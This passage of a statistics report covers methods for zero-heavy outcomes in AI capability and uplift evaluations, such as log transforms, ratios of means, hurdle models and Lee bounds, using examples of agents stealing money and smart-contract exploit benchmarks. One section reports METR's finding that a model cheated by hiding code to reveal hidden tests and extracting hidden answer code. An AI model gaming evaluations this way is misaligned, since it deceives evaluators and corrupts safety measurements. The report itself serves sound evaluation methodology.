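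Both problems arise because no percentage describes a change from zero to $1,000, so the value the transformation gives that change depends on the unit. In dollars, turning a failure into a $1,000 success counts as much as multiplying an existing theft by 1,001, but in thousands of dollars it counts only as much as doubling one. The percentage increase in the size of a success doesn't depend on the unit, because a theft that grows from $1,000 to $2,000 has doubled in any currency. If the new agent had still succeeded only twice but taken $2,000 each time, the overall mean would also have doubled, and the increase measured by log(y + 1) in dollars would have been 1.4%.

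Changing the unit of y can reverse the result of a comparison that uses log(y + 1). Suppose one agent takes $100 in 4 of 100 attempts, and another takes $1,000 in 2 of 100. The second agent's mean across all attempts is $20, five times the first agent's $4. Comparing the means of log(y + 1) makes the second agent appear to do 4.5% worse if y is in dollars, but 1% better if y is in thousands of dollars.

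### Can a better transformation fix this?

*Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2023) proves a result about every continuous, increasing function that is defined at zero and behaves like the logarithm for large values. If two groups have different success rates, changing the outcome's units can make the average effect on such a function arbitrarily large or small. Multiplying the outcome by a large number *a* changes the estimate by about log(a) times the difference in success rates. In the bank example, going from dollars to cents adds log(100) × 0.02 = 0.092, which accounts for the increase from 0.138 to 0.230.

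Choosing a different constant doesn't help either, because it is equivalent to changing the unit. The difference between group averages is the same for log(y + 0.01) with y in dollars as for log(y + 1) with y in cents.

To test how much the choice of units matters in practice, Chen and Roth reran ten published analyses that used the inverse hyperbolic sine. They multiplied each outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, and changed nothing else. The estimated effect changed by more than 100% in five of the ten. It changed by less than 10% in only three, and in those three the treatment had almost no effect on the share of zeros. Uplift trials are the opposite case because they usually test for a change in the success rate, and therefore in the share of zeros.

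Thectoice of constant also changes what the analysis compares. *Why Transform Y?* (Mullahy and Norton, 2022) shows that as the constant shrinks, the results approach those of a rescaled comparison of successes and failures that ignores the size of each success. As it grows, they approach a comparison of ordinary means. The paper also applies the inverse hyperbolic sine to data on 445 disadvantaged workers, 31% of whom had no earnings in 1978. An extra dollar earned in 1975 was associated with either 17 cents or $21 of extra earnings in 1978, depending on the unit used inside the transformation.

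When successes vary in size, the choice of unit affects the P-value as well as the estimate. It doesn't affect the P-value in the bank example, because every success is the same size and the transformed outcome is just success or failure multiplied by a constant. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, simulated trials in which the treatment did nothing. With a fixed unit, about 5% of results were significant, as intended. When they picked the most significant result from a range of units, the share rose to between 10% and 11%. They also reanalysed 596 estimates from 46 papers. Between 14% and 37% of the estimates gained or lost significance after modest changes of unit or formula, depending on the change.

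### Three properties that conflict

Chen and Roth also show why square roots or other functions offer no escape. When outcomes can be zero, no measure of an effect can have all of these properties:

- It averages the effects on individuals, for example each participant's result with AI compared with the same participant's result without it.
- It doesn't depend on the unit.
- Testers can calculate it from the results of the two groups, without further assumptions.

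The last property is hard to satisfy because each participant in an uplift trial either has AI or does not, so nobody observes both results for the same person. The trial shows the distribution of outcomes in each group, but not which of the people who succeeded with AI would have failed without it. No remedy can have all three properties.

### The ratio of means

The simplest remedy is to divide one overall mean by the other. In the bank example, this gives $40/$20 = 2 in any currency. The ratio compares the groups but doesn't measure the average percentage change for individuals, so it lacks the first property.

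Testers can estimate it with Poisson regression, a method designed for counts that also works for dollar amounts. It models the mean as

mean outcome = e^(α + β × new),

where "new" is 1 for the new agent and 0 for the old one. The ratio of means is then e^β. With only two groups and no other variables, this is the same as dividing the observed means, but regression also lets testers adjust for differences between tasks. The outcomes don't have to follow a Poisson distribution as long as the formula for the mean is right. The standard errors do have to be "robust" ones, which don't rely on that distribution.

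In the bank example, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is 0.4 to 11. Six successes are too few to tell whether the new agent is better, and the small percentage produced by log(y + 1) obscured this uncertainty.

The ratio of means has two weaknesses in zero-heavy data. First, a single large success can dominate it. In the four-bank example from the start of the report, one theft of $4,600 made up 77% of all the money taken. Giving a large theft that much weight is appropriate if the estimand is expected losses, since every stolen dollar counts equally, but less appropriate for judging how reliably an agent can steal. Second, the ratio has no finite value if the comparison group has no successes, so Poisson regression fails just as logistic regression does. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not run Poisson versions of 45% of the estimates in their sample, though often for reasons that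 a simple trial would avoid, such as negative outcomes or missing software.

### An explicit value for a first success

Testers who want to give large thefts less weight can instead explicitly choose how much a success is worth. Chen and Roth suggest using log(y) for successes and −x for failures, where x is the value placed on moving from zero to one unit.

Suppose testers use $100, the smallest theft they consider worth counting, as the unit. They decide that going from nothing to $100 matters as much as increasing an existing theft tenfold, so x = log(10) = 2.3. A failure then has a value of −2.3, and a theft of $1,000, which is ten units, has a value of log(10) = 2.3. A success is therefore worth 4.6 more than a failure, and the new agent's two extra successes in 100 attempts raise the average by 0.092.

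This measure still depends on the unit, but so does the meaning of x, and both are now explicit. If the testers switch to cents, they have to restate x in cents too, and the result stays the same. However, somebody has to choose x, and a bank and a national security agency might choose very differently. Fitzgerald and colleagues list this method among those that don't solve the underlying problem. It does at least keep testers from making the choice by accident, provided they fix x before they see the results and show how the answer changes under other values.

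### A shift that grows with the mean

Benatia and colleagues keep the logarithm but replace the fixed constant with one proportional to the average that the model predicts. In its simplest form, they analyse

log((1 − λ)y + λμ),

where μ is the predicted mean for that attempt and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If testers convert dollars to cents, y and μ both increase a hundredfold, so the estimated ratio stays the same. Since μ has to be estimated from the same data, a computer runs an ordinary regression, updates μ and repeats until the answer settles.

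The number is hard to interpret even though it doesn't depend on the unit. In the bank example, the ratio between the new agent and the old one is 2.3 with λ = 0.99 and about 15 with λ = 0.9. It approaches the true ratio of means, 2, only as λ approaches 1. Lower values of λ approximate other kinds of average, but the approximation relies on outcomes within a group being fairly similar, which they aren't when 96% of them are zeros.

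The full procedure therefore moves λ towards 1 and then solves the exact equation for the mean. For a simple comparison of two groups, the result is the ratio of means, so testers gain a reliable way to compute that ratio but no new estimand. The method also requires every group to have at least one nonzero outcome.

### The case for transforming anyway

In Development Impact's *Interpreting treatment effects on an inverse hyperbolic sine outcome variable and alternatives*, World Bank economist David McKenzie explains sympathetically why people use these transformations. Incomes and profits contain zeros and a few very large values, and those few values can determine an ordinary average almost entirely. Researchers adopted the inverse hyperbolic sine because they disliked the older options. One was to drop the zeros, but Bellemare objects that this limits how widely the findings apply.

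McKenzie concludes that the recent criticism is "not quite the death knell" for the transformation. Researchers can still report an effect on the inverse hyperbolic sine of profits in dollars, as long as they don't call it a percentage. Chen and Roth agree that a transformation is appropriate when it reflects how much each outcome matters, in a stated unit. A tester who believes that the harm from a theft grows like log(1 + dollars) can therefore average log(1 + dollars), but few people could defend a similar belief about the harm from a pathogen or a stolen database.

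According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, an influential 2020 guide by Bellemare and Wichman recommends the inverse hyperbolic sine only when the smallest value is at least 10, and suggests that other methods may be better when more than a third of values are zero. A zero-heavy outcome fails the second condition by definition. Choosing a smaller unit so that every success has a large value meets the first condition, but makes the result depend almost entirely on the success rate. Mullahy and Norton found in simulations that log(y + 1) and the inverse hyperbolic sine gave badly wrong estimates whether 5%, 30% or 80% of outcomes were zero. Ordinary means and Poisson regression did well in all three cases.

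Some of the usual alternatives for skewed data also fail when most attempts score zero. McKenzie mentions winsorising, which replaces extreme values with a cap, often the 95th or 99th percentile. If 4% of attempts succeed, the 95th percentile is zero, and capping there turns every success into a zero. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of outliers with quantile regression, which compares medians or other percentiles. In the bank example, every percentile up to the 96th is zero in both groups, so comparing them shows no difference.

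Power means are more usable. To calculate one of order one-half, testers average the square roots of the outcomes and square the result. Benatia and colleagues show that ratios of such means don't depend on the unit, can include zeros and give large values less weight. In the bank example, however, the ratio is 2² = 4. Every theft by the old agent would have to be four times as large to match the new agent's average square root, but readers could easily mistake the ratio for a fourfold increase in money stolen.

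### Adding half a success

Testers who compare success rates often meet a similar problem with a different constant. Suppose nobody in an unaided group of 50 succeeds, compared with 3 of 50 people with AI. The odds ratio would require division by zero, so many analysts apply a **continuity correction**, which adds a small number to all four counts of successes and failures. Adding 0.5 gives

(3.5 / 47.5) / (0.5 / 50.5) ≈ 7.4.

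Adding 0.1 instead gives an odds ratio of about 33, and adding 0.01 gives about 320. The ratio grows without limit as the constant shrinks, because the unaided group's odds depend almost entirely on the constant.

Adding 0.5 is better justified than adding 1 in log(y + 1), because it removes much of the bias in the estimated log odds ratio and gives the same answer here as Firth's penalised regression. But when no unaided participant succeeded, adding a constant provides no information about how often unaided people succeed. With 0.5, the usual 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.4 to about 150, and with 0.1 it runs from 0.06 to about 18,000. Reporting "seven times the odds" without an interval hides the fact that the estimate depends mostly on the choice of 0.5.

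The correction can also create a spurious effect when the groups differ in size. If 0 of 20 people with AI and 0 of 100 people without it succeed, adding 0.5 to each count gives an odds ratio of 4.9 in favour of AI. The constant makes up a larger share of the smaller group, so that group appears more successful.

Applying the correction separately to many small tasks has the opposite effect. Suppose that on each of ten tasks, one of five people succeeds with AI and none of five succeeds without it. The corrected odds ratio is 3.7 for every task, so the average is also 3.7. Combining the counts first gives 10 of 50 against 0 of 50, with a corrected odds ratio of 26. The task-by-task estimate is lower because it adds five imaginary successes to each group, which obscures the difference made by the ten real ones.

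Analysts can avoid the constant by reporting measures that remain finite. For 3 successes in 50 against 0 in 50, the difference in success rates is 6 percentage points, and an interval built from the two groups' Wilson intervals runs from −2 to 16 points. The ratio of success rates is above about 0.6 with 95% confidence and has no upper limit, by the previous section's formula for successes that all fall in one group. Neither result shows that AI helps, because the interval for the difference includes zero and the lower limit for the ratio is below 1.

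### Merging and dropping attempts

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. Sixty never properly start, and 4 of the remaining 40 succeed. The success rate is 4% if all attempts count and 10% if only the started ones do. The exact 95% upper bounds are further apart, at 8.9% and 21.4%, because dropping 60 attempts also leaves less data.

The right figure depends on the estimand and on why the attempts didn't start. For a question about the public product, refusals count as failures, so the rate is 4% if the agent refused all 60. If the test server was down, the 60 zeros are structural and 10% is the better estimate. If 40 attempts ended in refusals and 20 in server faults, the rate for the public product is 4 of 80, or 5%. Testers who record all 60 only as zeros can't tell these cases apart later.

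Dropping the 60 attempts also assumes that they would have gone like the other 40. That is plausible if the server failed at random, but doubtful if the agent refused the most dangerous tasks and those were also the hardest, or if long tasks were more likely to crash. Without this assumption, the data only show that between 4 and 64 of the 100 attempts would have succeeded if all of them had started. Rerunning the 60 with the fault repaired would narrow that range far more than any statistical adjustment.

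Testers can also bias the result by inspecting failures more closely than successes, as people naturally do. If they search only the failed transcripts for broken tools and drop the affected attempts, every exclusion raises the success rate. Faults can also produce false successes, for instance when a misconfigured server reveals the answer. Testers should therefore write the exclusion rules before scoring and apply them to all attempts.

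Dropping people who never started an uplift trial carries the same risk as dropping those who leave early. If AI helps weaker participants start, it can appear to lower the success rate even when it raises it. Suppose 80 of 100 people with AI start and 8 finish, while 40 of 100 people without AI start and 6 finish. The success rates with and without AI are 8% and 6% among everyone assigned, but 10% and 15% among those who started.

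### Reducing grades to pass or fail

Testers can also lose information by merging different successes. Suppose one agent steals $100 in 10 of 100 attempts, and another steals $50,000 in 2 of 100. If any theft counts as a pass, the first agent looks five times as dangerous as the second. If a pass requires at least $1,000, the first agent never passes and the second passes 2% of the time. Averaged over all attempts, including failures, the first agent steals $10 per attempt and the second steals $1,000.

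A pass mark is sensible when it matches the decision the results will inform. A bank that insures itself against losses above $10,000 may care only how often a theft exceeds that amount. The pass rate also doesn't depend on the currency, and one enormous theft can't dominate it. Chen and Roth suggest reporting the effect at several pass marks, which preserves much of the information about size. The testers should choose the pass marks beforehand, because if they try enough of them, one is likely to show a difference by chance.

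The amount of information lost by recording only passes and failures depends on where the pass mark falls. Suppose attempts' scores follow a bell curve, and a new model raises them all by the same small amount. A pass mark at the median discards about a third of the information about that change. If only the top 5% of scores pass, testers need about four and a half times as many attempts to detect the change as they would with full scores. As with ordinal regression, the advantage of using full scores disappears if the new model improves only weak attempts.

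### Averaging only the successes

Some analysts drop all the zeros and compare the average size of successes in the two groups. This is a legitimate way to measure how much damage a typical success does, but a difference between the groups doesn't show how AI changed what any particular person could do.

Suppose 2 of 100 people succeed without AI and take $1,000 each. With AI, the same two people would take $1,500 each, and two others who fail without AI would take $100 each. Nobody does worse with AI, and the overall mean rises from $20 to $32. Yet the mean among those who succeed falls from $1,000 to $800, because it now includes the two $100 successes.

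Benatia and colleagues write the ratio of overall means as the ratio of success rates times the ratio of mean success sizes, which here is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. This equation always holds, but they warn that the two mean success sizes may describe different people. Modelling rate and size separately shows both ratios but does not remove this difficulty.

Testers can put limits on the effect of AI for people who would succeed with or without it. Chen and Roth recommend Lee bounds, which assume that AI never turns a success into a failure. With success rates of 4% with AI and 2% without, half of the people who succeed with AI would also have succeeded without it, but the data don't show which half. If they are the two who took $100, AI cut their takings by 90%. If they are the two who took $1,500, AI raised their takings by 50%. The true effect in this example is the 50% increase, but the bounds run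 from a 90% cut to a 50% increase even before allowing for chance.

### When cheating decides the result

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which how it treated one kind of attempt mattered more than ordinary sampling error (METR, 2026). METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

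The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold.

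| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the standard method's interval is only eight times the lower end. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate and its interval could not tell how much the result depended on a scoring rule.

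If the estimand is what the model can do by permitted means, counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could never have solved the task honestly, while counting every one as a success assumes that it always could have. These assumptions give the lowest and highest possible estimates of the success rate, like the 4% and 64% for the attempts that never started.

Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the attempts where it didn't cheat. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the time horizon. With so little evidence left, the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

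METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. It relied instead on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. More attempts of the same kind would not have made the measurement robust, because the model would presumably have kept cheating. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help. Fixing the bugs and rerunning the affected tasks might also help.

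Some of the cheating might count as success for a different estimand. An agent that extracts hidden source code from its test environment has shown a skill that matters to someone worried about break-ins, though not that it can write the software it was asked for.

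## How does a model with separate parts for success and size work?

A **two-part model**, also known as a hurdle model, uses one regression on all attempts to predict whether an attempt succeeds, and another on only the successes to predict how large they are. Multiplying the predicted probability of success by the predicted mean size of a success gives the overall mean.

Health economists use such models for medical spending, because many people spend nothing in a year and a few spend a great deal. Souto, Wang and Shuryak (2026), in *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes*, trace the approach to Cragg's "double-hurdle" model, published in 1971, and to later work on medical costs and on counts, including a 1986 paper by Mullahy, who also co-wrote *Why Transform Y?*

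### Fitting the two parts

In the four-bank example, the model failed 17 times and stole $400, $1,000 and $4,600 in its three successes. Let p be the success rate and f(y) the probability density of a success of size y. A failure has probability 1 − p, and a success of size y contributes p × f(y). The likelihood of the whole record is therefore

p³(1 − p)¹⁷ × f(400) × f(1,000) × f(4,600).

The first two terms contain only the success rate, and the rest contain only the sizes. The likelihood is therefore highest at p = 3/20 whatever f is, and the best f doesn't depend on p. Testers can fit the two parts separately and get the same estimates as they would by fitting them together. Souto and colleagues show that separate fitting also works in a Bayesian analysis if the priors for the two parts are independent.

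Testers have to fit the two parts together if the parts share a parameter. For example, a model of an uplift trial might include a single skill term for each participant that raises both the chance of success and its size.

The part for success is usually a logistic regression. For sizes in dollars, a common choice is a gamma regression,

mean success size = e^(γ + δ × AI),

where AI is 1 for attempts with AI and 0 for the rest, so e^δ is the ratio of the two mean sizes. The gamma distribution suits amounts whose spread grows in proportion to their mean. Another option is a log-normal model, which treats the logarithm of the size as following a bell curve.

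If successes come in grades, such as control of one account, one server or a whole network, the second part can be an ordinal regression. *Linked-Tucker Factorized Individualized Regression for Paired Multivariate Categorical Outcomes* (Roy, Gaskins and colleagues, 2026) models dental disease this way, with a logistic part for whether a tooth surface is affected and an ordinal part for how badly. Higher fluoride exposure was associated with higher odds of fluorosis, a change in the enamel, and with more severe fluorosis where it occurred. The ordinal model that Hong and colleagues used for laboratory steps had a single AI effect across all steps, including the first. A hurdle version would allow for AI helping people start without assuming that it also helps them finish.

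The size part is fitted only to successes. A trial with 200 attempts and six successes gives it six data points, too few to tell a gamma distribution from a log-normal one or to adjust for several features of the tasks. If one group has no successes, the model can't estimate that group's mean success size. Testers can still bound the overall mean if they know the largest possible size of a success. After 50 attempts with no successes, the success rate is below 5.8% with 95% confidence, so if no account holds more than $10,000, the overall mean is below about $580 per attempt.

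### Sizes modelled in logarithms

A log-normal model estimates the average logarithm of the size, and converting that average back to dollars underestimates the mean. The three thefts have a mean of $2,000, but their average logarithm is 7.11, and e^7.11 is about $1,225. This lower figure is the geometric mean, which gives the large theft less weight.

If sizes are log-normal, multiplying by e^(σ²/2) corrects the gap, where σ² is the variance of the logarithms. For the three thefts, σ² is 1.52, so the correction factor is 2.14 and the estimated mean is about $2,620. That is 31% above the observed mean, mainly because three values give a poor estimate of σ² and the exponential magnifies any error in it.

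Duan's smearing estimator, published in 1983, corrects the predictions without the log-normal formula. For each success, testers divide the actual size by the size predicted from the logarithms. They then average these ratios and multiply every prediction by that average. The three ratios are 0.33, 0.82 and 3.75, which average 1.63, and multiplying the predicted $1,225 by 1.63 gives the observed mean of $2,000. In a regression with several variables, the predictions differ between attempts, but the steps are the same.

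Smearing assumes that the logarithms are equally spread out in every group. Suppose two agents both have a geometric mean theft of $1,000, but σ is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other. If sizes are log-normal, their mean thefts are about $1,130 and $3,080. Comparing average logarithms would miss this difference, and so would applying one smearing factor to both agents. Souto and colleagues checked this assumption on simulated data. In the two settings that violated it most, letting the factor vary with the predicted size typically lowered the estimated average effect by 18% and 25%. A gamma regression models the mean directly, so it needs no conversion from logarithms.

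### Zero-inflated models

The success part records that an attempt scored zero, but not why. For example, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a two-part model to analyse 13,929 answers from AI web search, counting the relevant pages that each system read but did not cite. A zero could mean that the system had cited everything it read, or that it had read nothing, as in 34% of answers from Google's Gemini. It could also mean that the provider had left uncited pages out of its log, as Strauss and colleagues suspect OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

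A **zero-inflated model** tries to separate two sources of zeros. It assumes that a share π of tasks are impossible and that every attempt at the others succeeds with probability p. The chance of no successes in m attempts at a task is then

π + (1 − π)(1 − p)^m.

The π term accounts for structural zeros, and the second term accounts for sampling zeros. With one attempt per task, the chance of success is (1 − π)p, so single attempts can't separate π from p. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid model for zero-inflated proportion data*, likewise find that units with only one trial add no information to their estimator of the success probability.

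Repeated attempts help distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones only if there are enough successes. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of 40 tasks and succeeds once on each of three tasks. These results are only 1.8 times as likely under a uniform 1.5% success rate as under a mixture in which 82% of tasks are impossible and the rest have a 10% success rate. Yet with 100 attempts per task, the agent would solve 78% of tasks under the uniform rate and 18% under the mixture. If all three successes had come from one task, the evidence for a mixture would be strong. That result would be nearly 1,900 times as likely if 2.5% of tasks had a 60% success rate and the rest were impossible as it would be under the uniform 1.5% rate.

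For sizes in dollars, a zero-inflated model is identical to a two-part model, because gamma and log-normal amounts are never exactly zero and all the zeros must come from the other component. The two models differ for counts, such as the number of accounts an agent empties, because an ordinary count distribution can also produce zeros. Even for counts, both models fit the data equally well if they include no other variables and there are more zeros than the count distribution predicts. The estimated share of structural zeros then depends entirely on assuming that the distribution fitted to the positive counts also holds at zero.

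Outside information makes the separation much easier. Zheng and colleagues use a survey of fishing hauls off the north-eastern United States, in which 2,958 hauls from places where the bottom water was warmer than 18°C contained one Atlantic cod among about 88 million fish. Hauls from colder water contained millions of cod. Researchers can therefore use temperature to identify places where a haul had practically no chance of finding cod. In an elicitation trial, testers can identify an attempt that had practically no chance of success from a log showing that the server never started, without using a model to infer it.

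The vocabulary also varies. In *A Probabilistic Model for Zero-Inflated Count Tensors with Structured Latent Representations*, Tuzhilina and Zhen (2026) study contacts between stretches of DNA. They call zeros from the ordinary count process "structural" and zeros where the measurement missed a real contact "false". Zheng and colleagues use the terms in nearly the opposite way, so a reported share of structural zeros can't be interpreted without its definition.

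### How much uncertainty each part adds

Suppose an old agent succeeds in 6 of 200 attempts with a mean success size of 10, and a new agent succeeds in 12 of 200 with a mean success size of 20. For each agent, the standard deviation of the success sizes equals their mean. Counting failures as zero, the overall means are 0.3 and 1.2, a ratio of 4.

To get an interval, testers work with the logarithm of the ratio. For a group with k successes in n attempts, the variance of the logarithm of the overall mean is approximately

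(1/k − 1/n) + c²/k,

where c is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. The bracket comes from the success rate and the last term from the sizes. The two parts have separate likelihoods, so their variances simply add.

| | Old agent | New agent | Ratio | 95% interval | Variance of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3% | 6% | 2 | 0.77 to 5.2 | 0.24 |
| Mean success size | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.75 to 5.3 | 0.25 |
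| Overall mean | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.0 to 15.8 | 0.49 |

Rate and size contribute almost equally to the total variance of 0.49. This variance gives a standard error of 0.7, and 4 × e^(±1.96 × 0.7) gives the interval in the last row. Both ratios are estimated to be above 1, though neither is clearly above 1 on its own. The interval for their product just excludes 1, with a lower limit of 1.01, but that margin is too thin to rely on with six successes. For example, if the sizes follow an exponential distribution, the exact interval for the size ratio is 0.66 to 5.1, so the approximation puts the lower limit slightly too high.

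Sizes account for more of the variance when they are more spread out. If every success in a group had the same size, the interval for the overall ratio would run only from 1.5 to 10.4. If the standard deviation of the sizes were three times their mean, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 88, and sizes would account for 90% of the variance.

A test of the overall mean can also miss a real change. If a new agent succeeds twice as often but takes half as much each time, the overall mean stays the same. Testing the two parts separately, or adding their test statistics, can detect this change. In the earlier example, the combined test is less sensitive than the test of the overall mean because it does not use the agreement in direction between the two effects. Its P-value is 14%, compared with 5% for the overall mean.

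### From $5,000 to $4.6 million

Thefts from smart contracts suit a two-part analysis because each success can be measured in money. In a project with Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets 60 minutes to write an exploit, which runs on a copy of the blockchain. The agent succeeds if its balance rises by at least 0.1 units of the chain's currency.

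The headline comparison uses only contracts robbed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, to limit the influence of training data. Over one year, the share of these contracts that agents could exploit rose from 2% to 55.88%, and the money they took rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, a factor of 920.

The final share represents 19 contracts, which implies a total of 34. But 2% of 34 is less than one contract, so the starting 2% must use a different denominator or be some kind of average. For example, one success among the 48 benchmark contracts that attackers robbed in 2025 would be 2.1%. If the starting result was one success worth $5,000, the rise splits as follows.

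| | Start | End | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts exploited | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Mean success size | $5,000 | $242,000 | 48 |
| Total taken | $5,000 | $4.6 million | 920 |

On this reading, the increase came more from larger thefts than from more frequent ones. However, two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 thefts average about $22,000, so excluding the two contracts reduces the size ratio from 48 to about 4. The ratio of success counts changes much less, from 19 to 17.

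The final figures also pool three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A contract counts as a success if any of them exploited it, and its value is the most any of them took. If the starting figure comes from a single model, part of the increase comes from the pooling. Opus 4.5 has a later cutoff, and it alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after that date, taking $3.7 million. About $3.5 million came from FPC, so its other 12 successes averaged roughly $17,000.

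FPC also shows why Xiao and colleagues prefer dollars to success rates. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw, so a pass-or-fail score would treat them as equal. But GPT-5 took only $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took more because it was more systematic about draining every pool of money the flaw exposed. Still, if Opus 4.5 had only matched GPT-5 on that contract, the pooled total would have been about $2.2 million instead of $4.6 million.

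Much of the variation in size comes from the contract rather than the agent. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the money lost, and concluded that revenue depends mainly on how much the contract held at the time. The mean success size therefore depends partly on which contracts are in the benchmark. Comparing agents on the same contract, as with FPC, removes that problem.

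They also report that revenue doubled about every 1.3 months, with a 90% interval from resampling the models' totals. The models faced largely the same contracts, so the interval does not measure how much the trend depends on including FPC. Calculated from the start and end figures alone, the doubling time would lengthen from about 1.2 months to 1.9 without the two largest thefts. Revenue would still be growing very fast, but the dollar trend is less certain than the increase in the number of contracts exploited.

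### Two finds in 2,849 contracts

In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476, so the profit was $218.

| | GPT-5 scan |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 2 of 2,849, or 0.07% |
| Mean success size | $1,847 |
| Overall mean per contract | $1.30 |
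| Cost per contract | $1.22 |

This scan shows that an agent can find profitable flaws that nobody has reported, but it is much weaker evidence that scanning is profitable overall. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 0.009% to 0.25%. Even if every find were worth exactly $1,847, the expected revenue per contract could be from $0.16 to $4.68, against a cost of $1.22. If a scan of this size finds two flaws on average, a repeat on similar contracts would find fewer than two, and lose money, about 41% of the time.

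The sizes are even less certain because there are only two of them. The larger find was worth about $2,500 on the day of the scan, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money. Xiao and colleagues also expect the cost per find to fall, since attackers could skip unpromising contracts and newer models need fewer tokens.

The scan's 0.07% success rate and the benchmark's 55.88% measure different things, because every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, while most of the 2,849 scanned contracts probably had none worth exploiting. The scan's success rate is the share of contracts with a profitable flaw multiplied by the agent's chance of exploiting one, which corresponds to (1 − π)p in a zero-inflated model. With one run per contract, the scan cannot separate these two factors. Its 0.07% is consistent with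 about four flawed contracts if GPT-5 can exploit half of them, or about 20 if it can exploit a tenth.

### When a few thefts hold most of the money

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts using two scores. The exploit ratio is the agent's profit divided by the original attacker's, capped at 1 and averaged over all cases. The other score is the total profit in dollars. Agents received the type of flaw and the vulnerable function, and had 30 minutes per case.

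| Model | Exploit ratio | Total taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | $57.4 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | $25.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | $45.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.37 | $44.7 million |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.25 | $35.0 million |

GPT-5.5 came first on both scores. (One sentence in the paper gives Opus 4.7 the lead in dollars, but the paper's table and a later passage contradict it.) Below first place, the two rankings differ considerably. GPT-5.4 almost matched GPT-5.5 on the exploit ratio but took less than half as much money. GLM-5.1 had a much lower ratio than GPT-5.4 but took nearly $10 million more.

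The exploit ratio behaves much like a success rate, because agents typically made no profit for many steps and then, once they understood the flaw, quickly took nearly everything available. The ratio also gives every case equal weight, whereas the dollar total depends mostly on the largest cases. Across the full benchmark of 541 thefts, the original attackers' median profit was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The largest theft, $513 million, was nearly half of the $1.1 billion total. Without it, the mean would be about $1.1 million.

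A distribution like this is **heavy-tailed**, meaning that very large values are rare but make up much of the total. If the profits are log-normal with that median and mean, about 91% of thefts are smaller than the mean. A sample of ten successes then has a 41% chance of including none above the mean, which makes the sample mean too low. Occasionally a sample includes a huge theft and its mean is far too high. Small trials therefore tend to underestimate the mean success size, and an ordinary error bar gives little warning because it is calculated from a sample that lacks the large values.

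Collecting more data improves the estimate of the mean only slowly. If the standard deviation equals the mean, testers need about eight successes to estimate the mean to within a factor of two either way with 95% confidence. For the log-normal distribution above, whose standard deviation is about 43 times its mean, the same calculation gives roughly 15,000 successes. Some distributions with even heavier tails have infinite variance, so the calculation does not apply to them.

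Testers can make the size part more stable by capping the value of each success, as the exploit ratio does, or by reporting the median success, but both change the estimand. An exchange that wants to know its expected losses needs the mean, including rare, very large thefts. Information about how much money each contract holds may improve the estimate of that mean more than further attempts by the agent would.

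### Different people succeed in each group

The main objection to comparing success sizes between two groups is that the successes may come from different people. Suppose two of 100 people succeed without AI and steal $100 each. In a similar group with AI, two people again steal $100 each, and four others steal $10 each. The mean success size falls from $100 to $40, although the total stolen rises from $200 to $240.

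Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start of the trial, but it does not make the participants who succeed in each group alike, so we can't reliably infer anything about any individual from the ratio of success sizes, 0.4. The overall means include everyone assigned, so their ratio, $2.40 to $2.00 per person, is a fair estimate of AI's effect on the average outcome.

**Principal strata** make the objection precise. They sort people by what would happen to them both with AI and without it.

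| Stratum | Without AI | With AI | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | Success | Success | 2% |
| Helped by AI | Failure | Success | 4% |
| Harmed by AI | Success | Failure | 0% |
| Fail either way | Failure | Failure | 94% |

Only people who would succeed with or without AI have two success sizes to compare, but someone who succeeds in the AI group could belong to either of the first two rows.

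Lee bounds limit the effect of AI on these people by assuming that the third row is empty. Testers calculate them in four steps.

1. Compare the success rates, 2% and 6%. Under the assumption, people who succeed either way make up a third of the successes in the AI group.
2. Keep the largest third of the AI group's successes and average them. The result is $100, the highest possible mean for these people with AI.
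3. Keep the smallest third and average them. The result is $10, the lowest possible mean.
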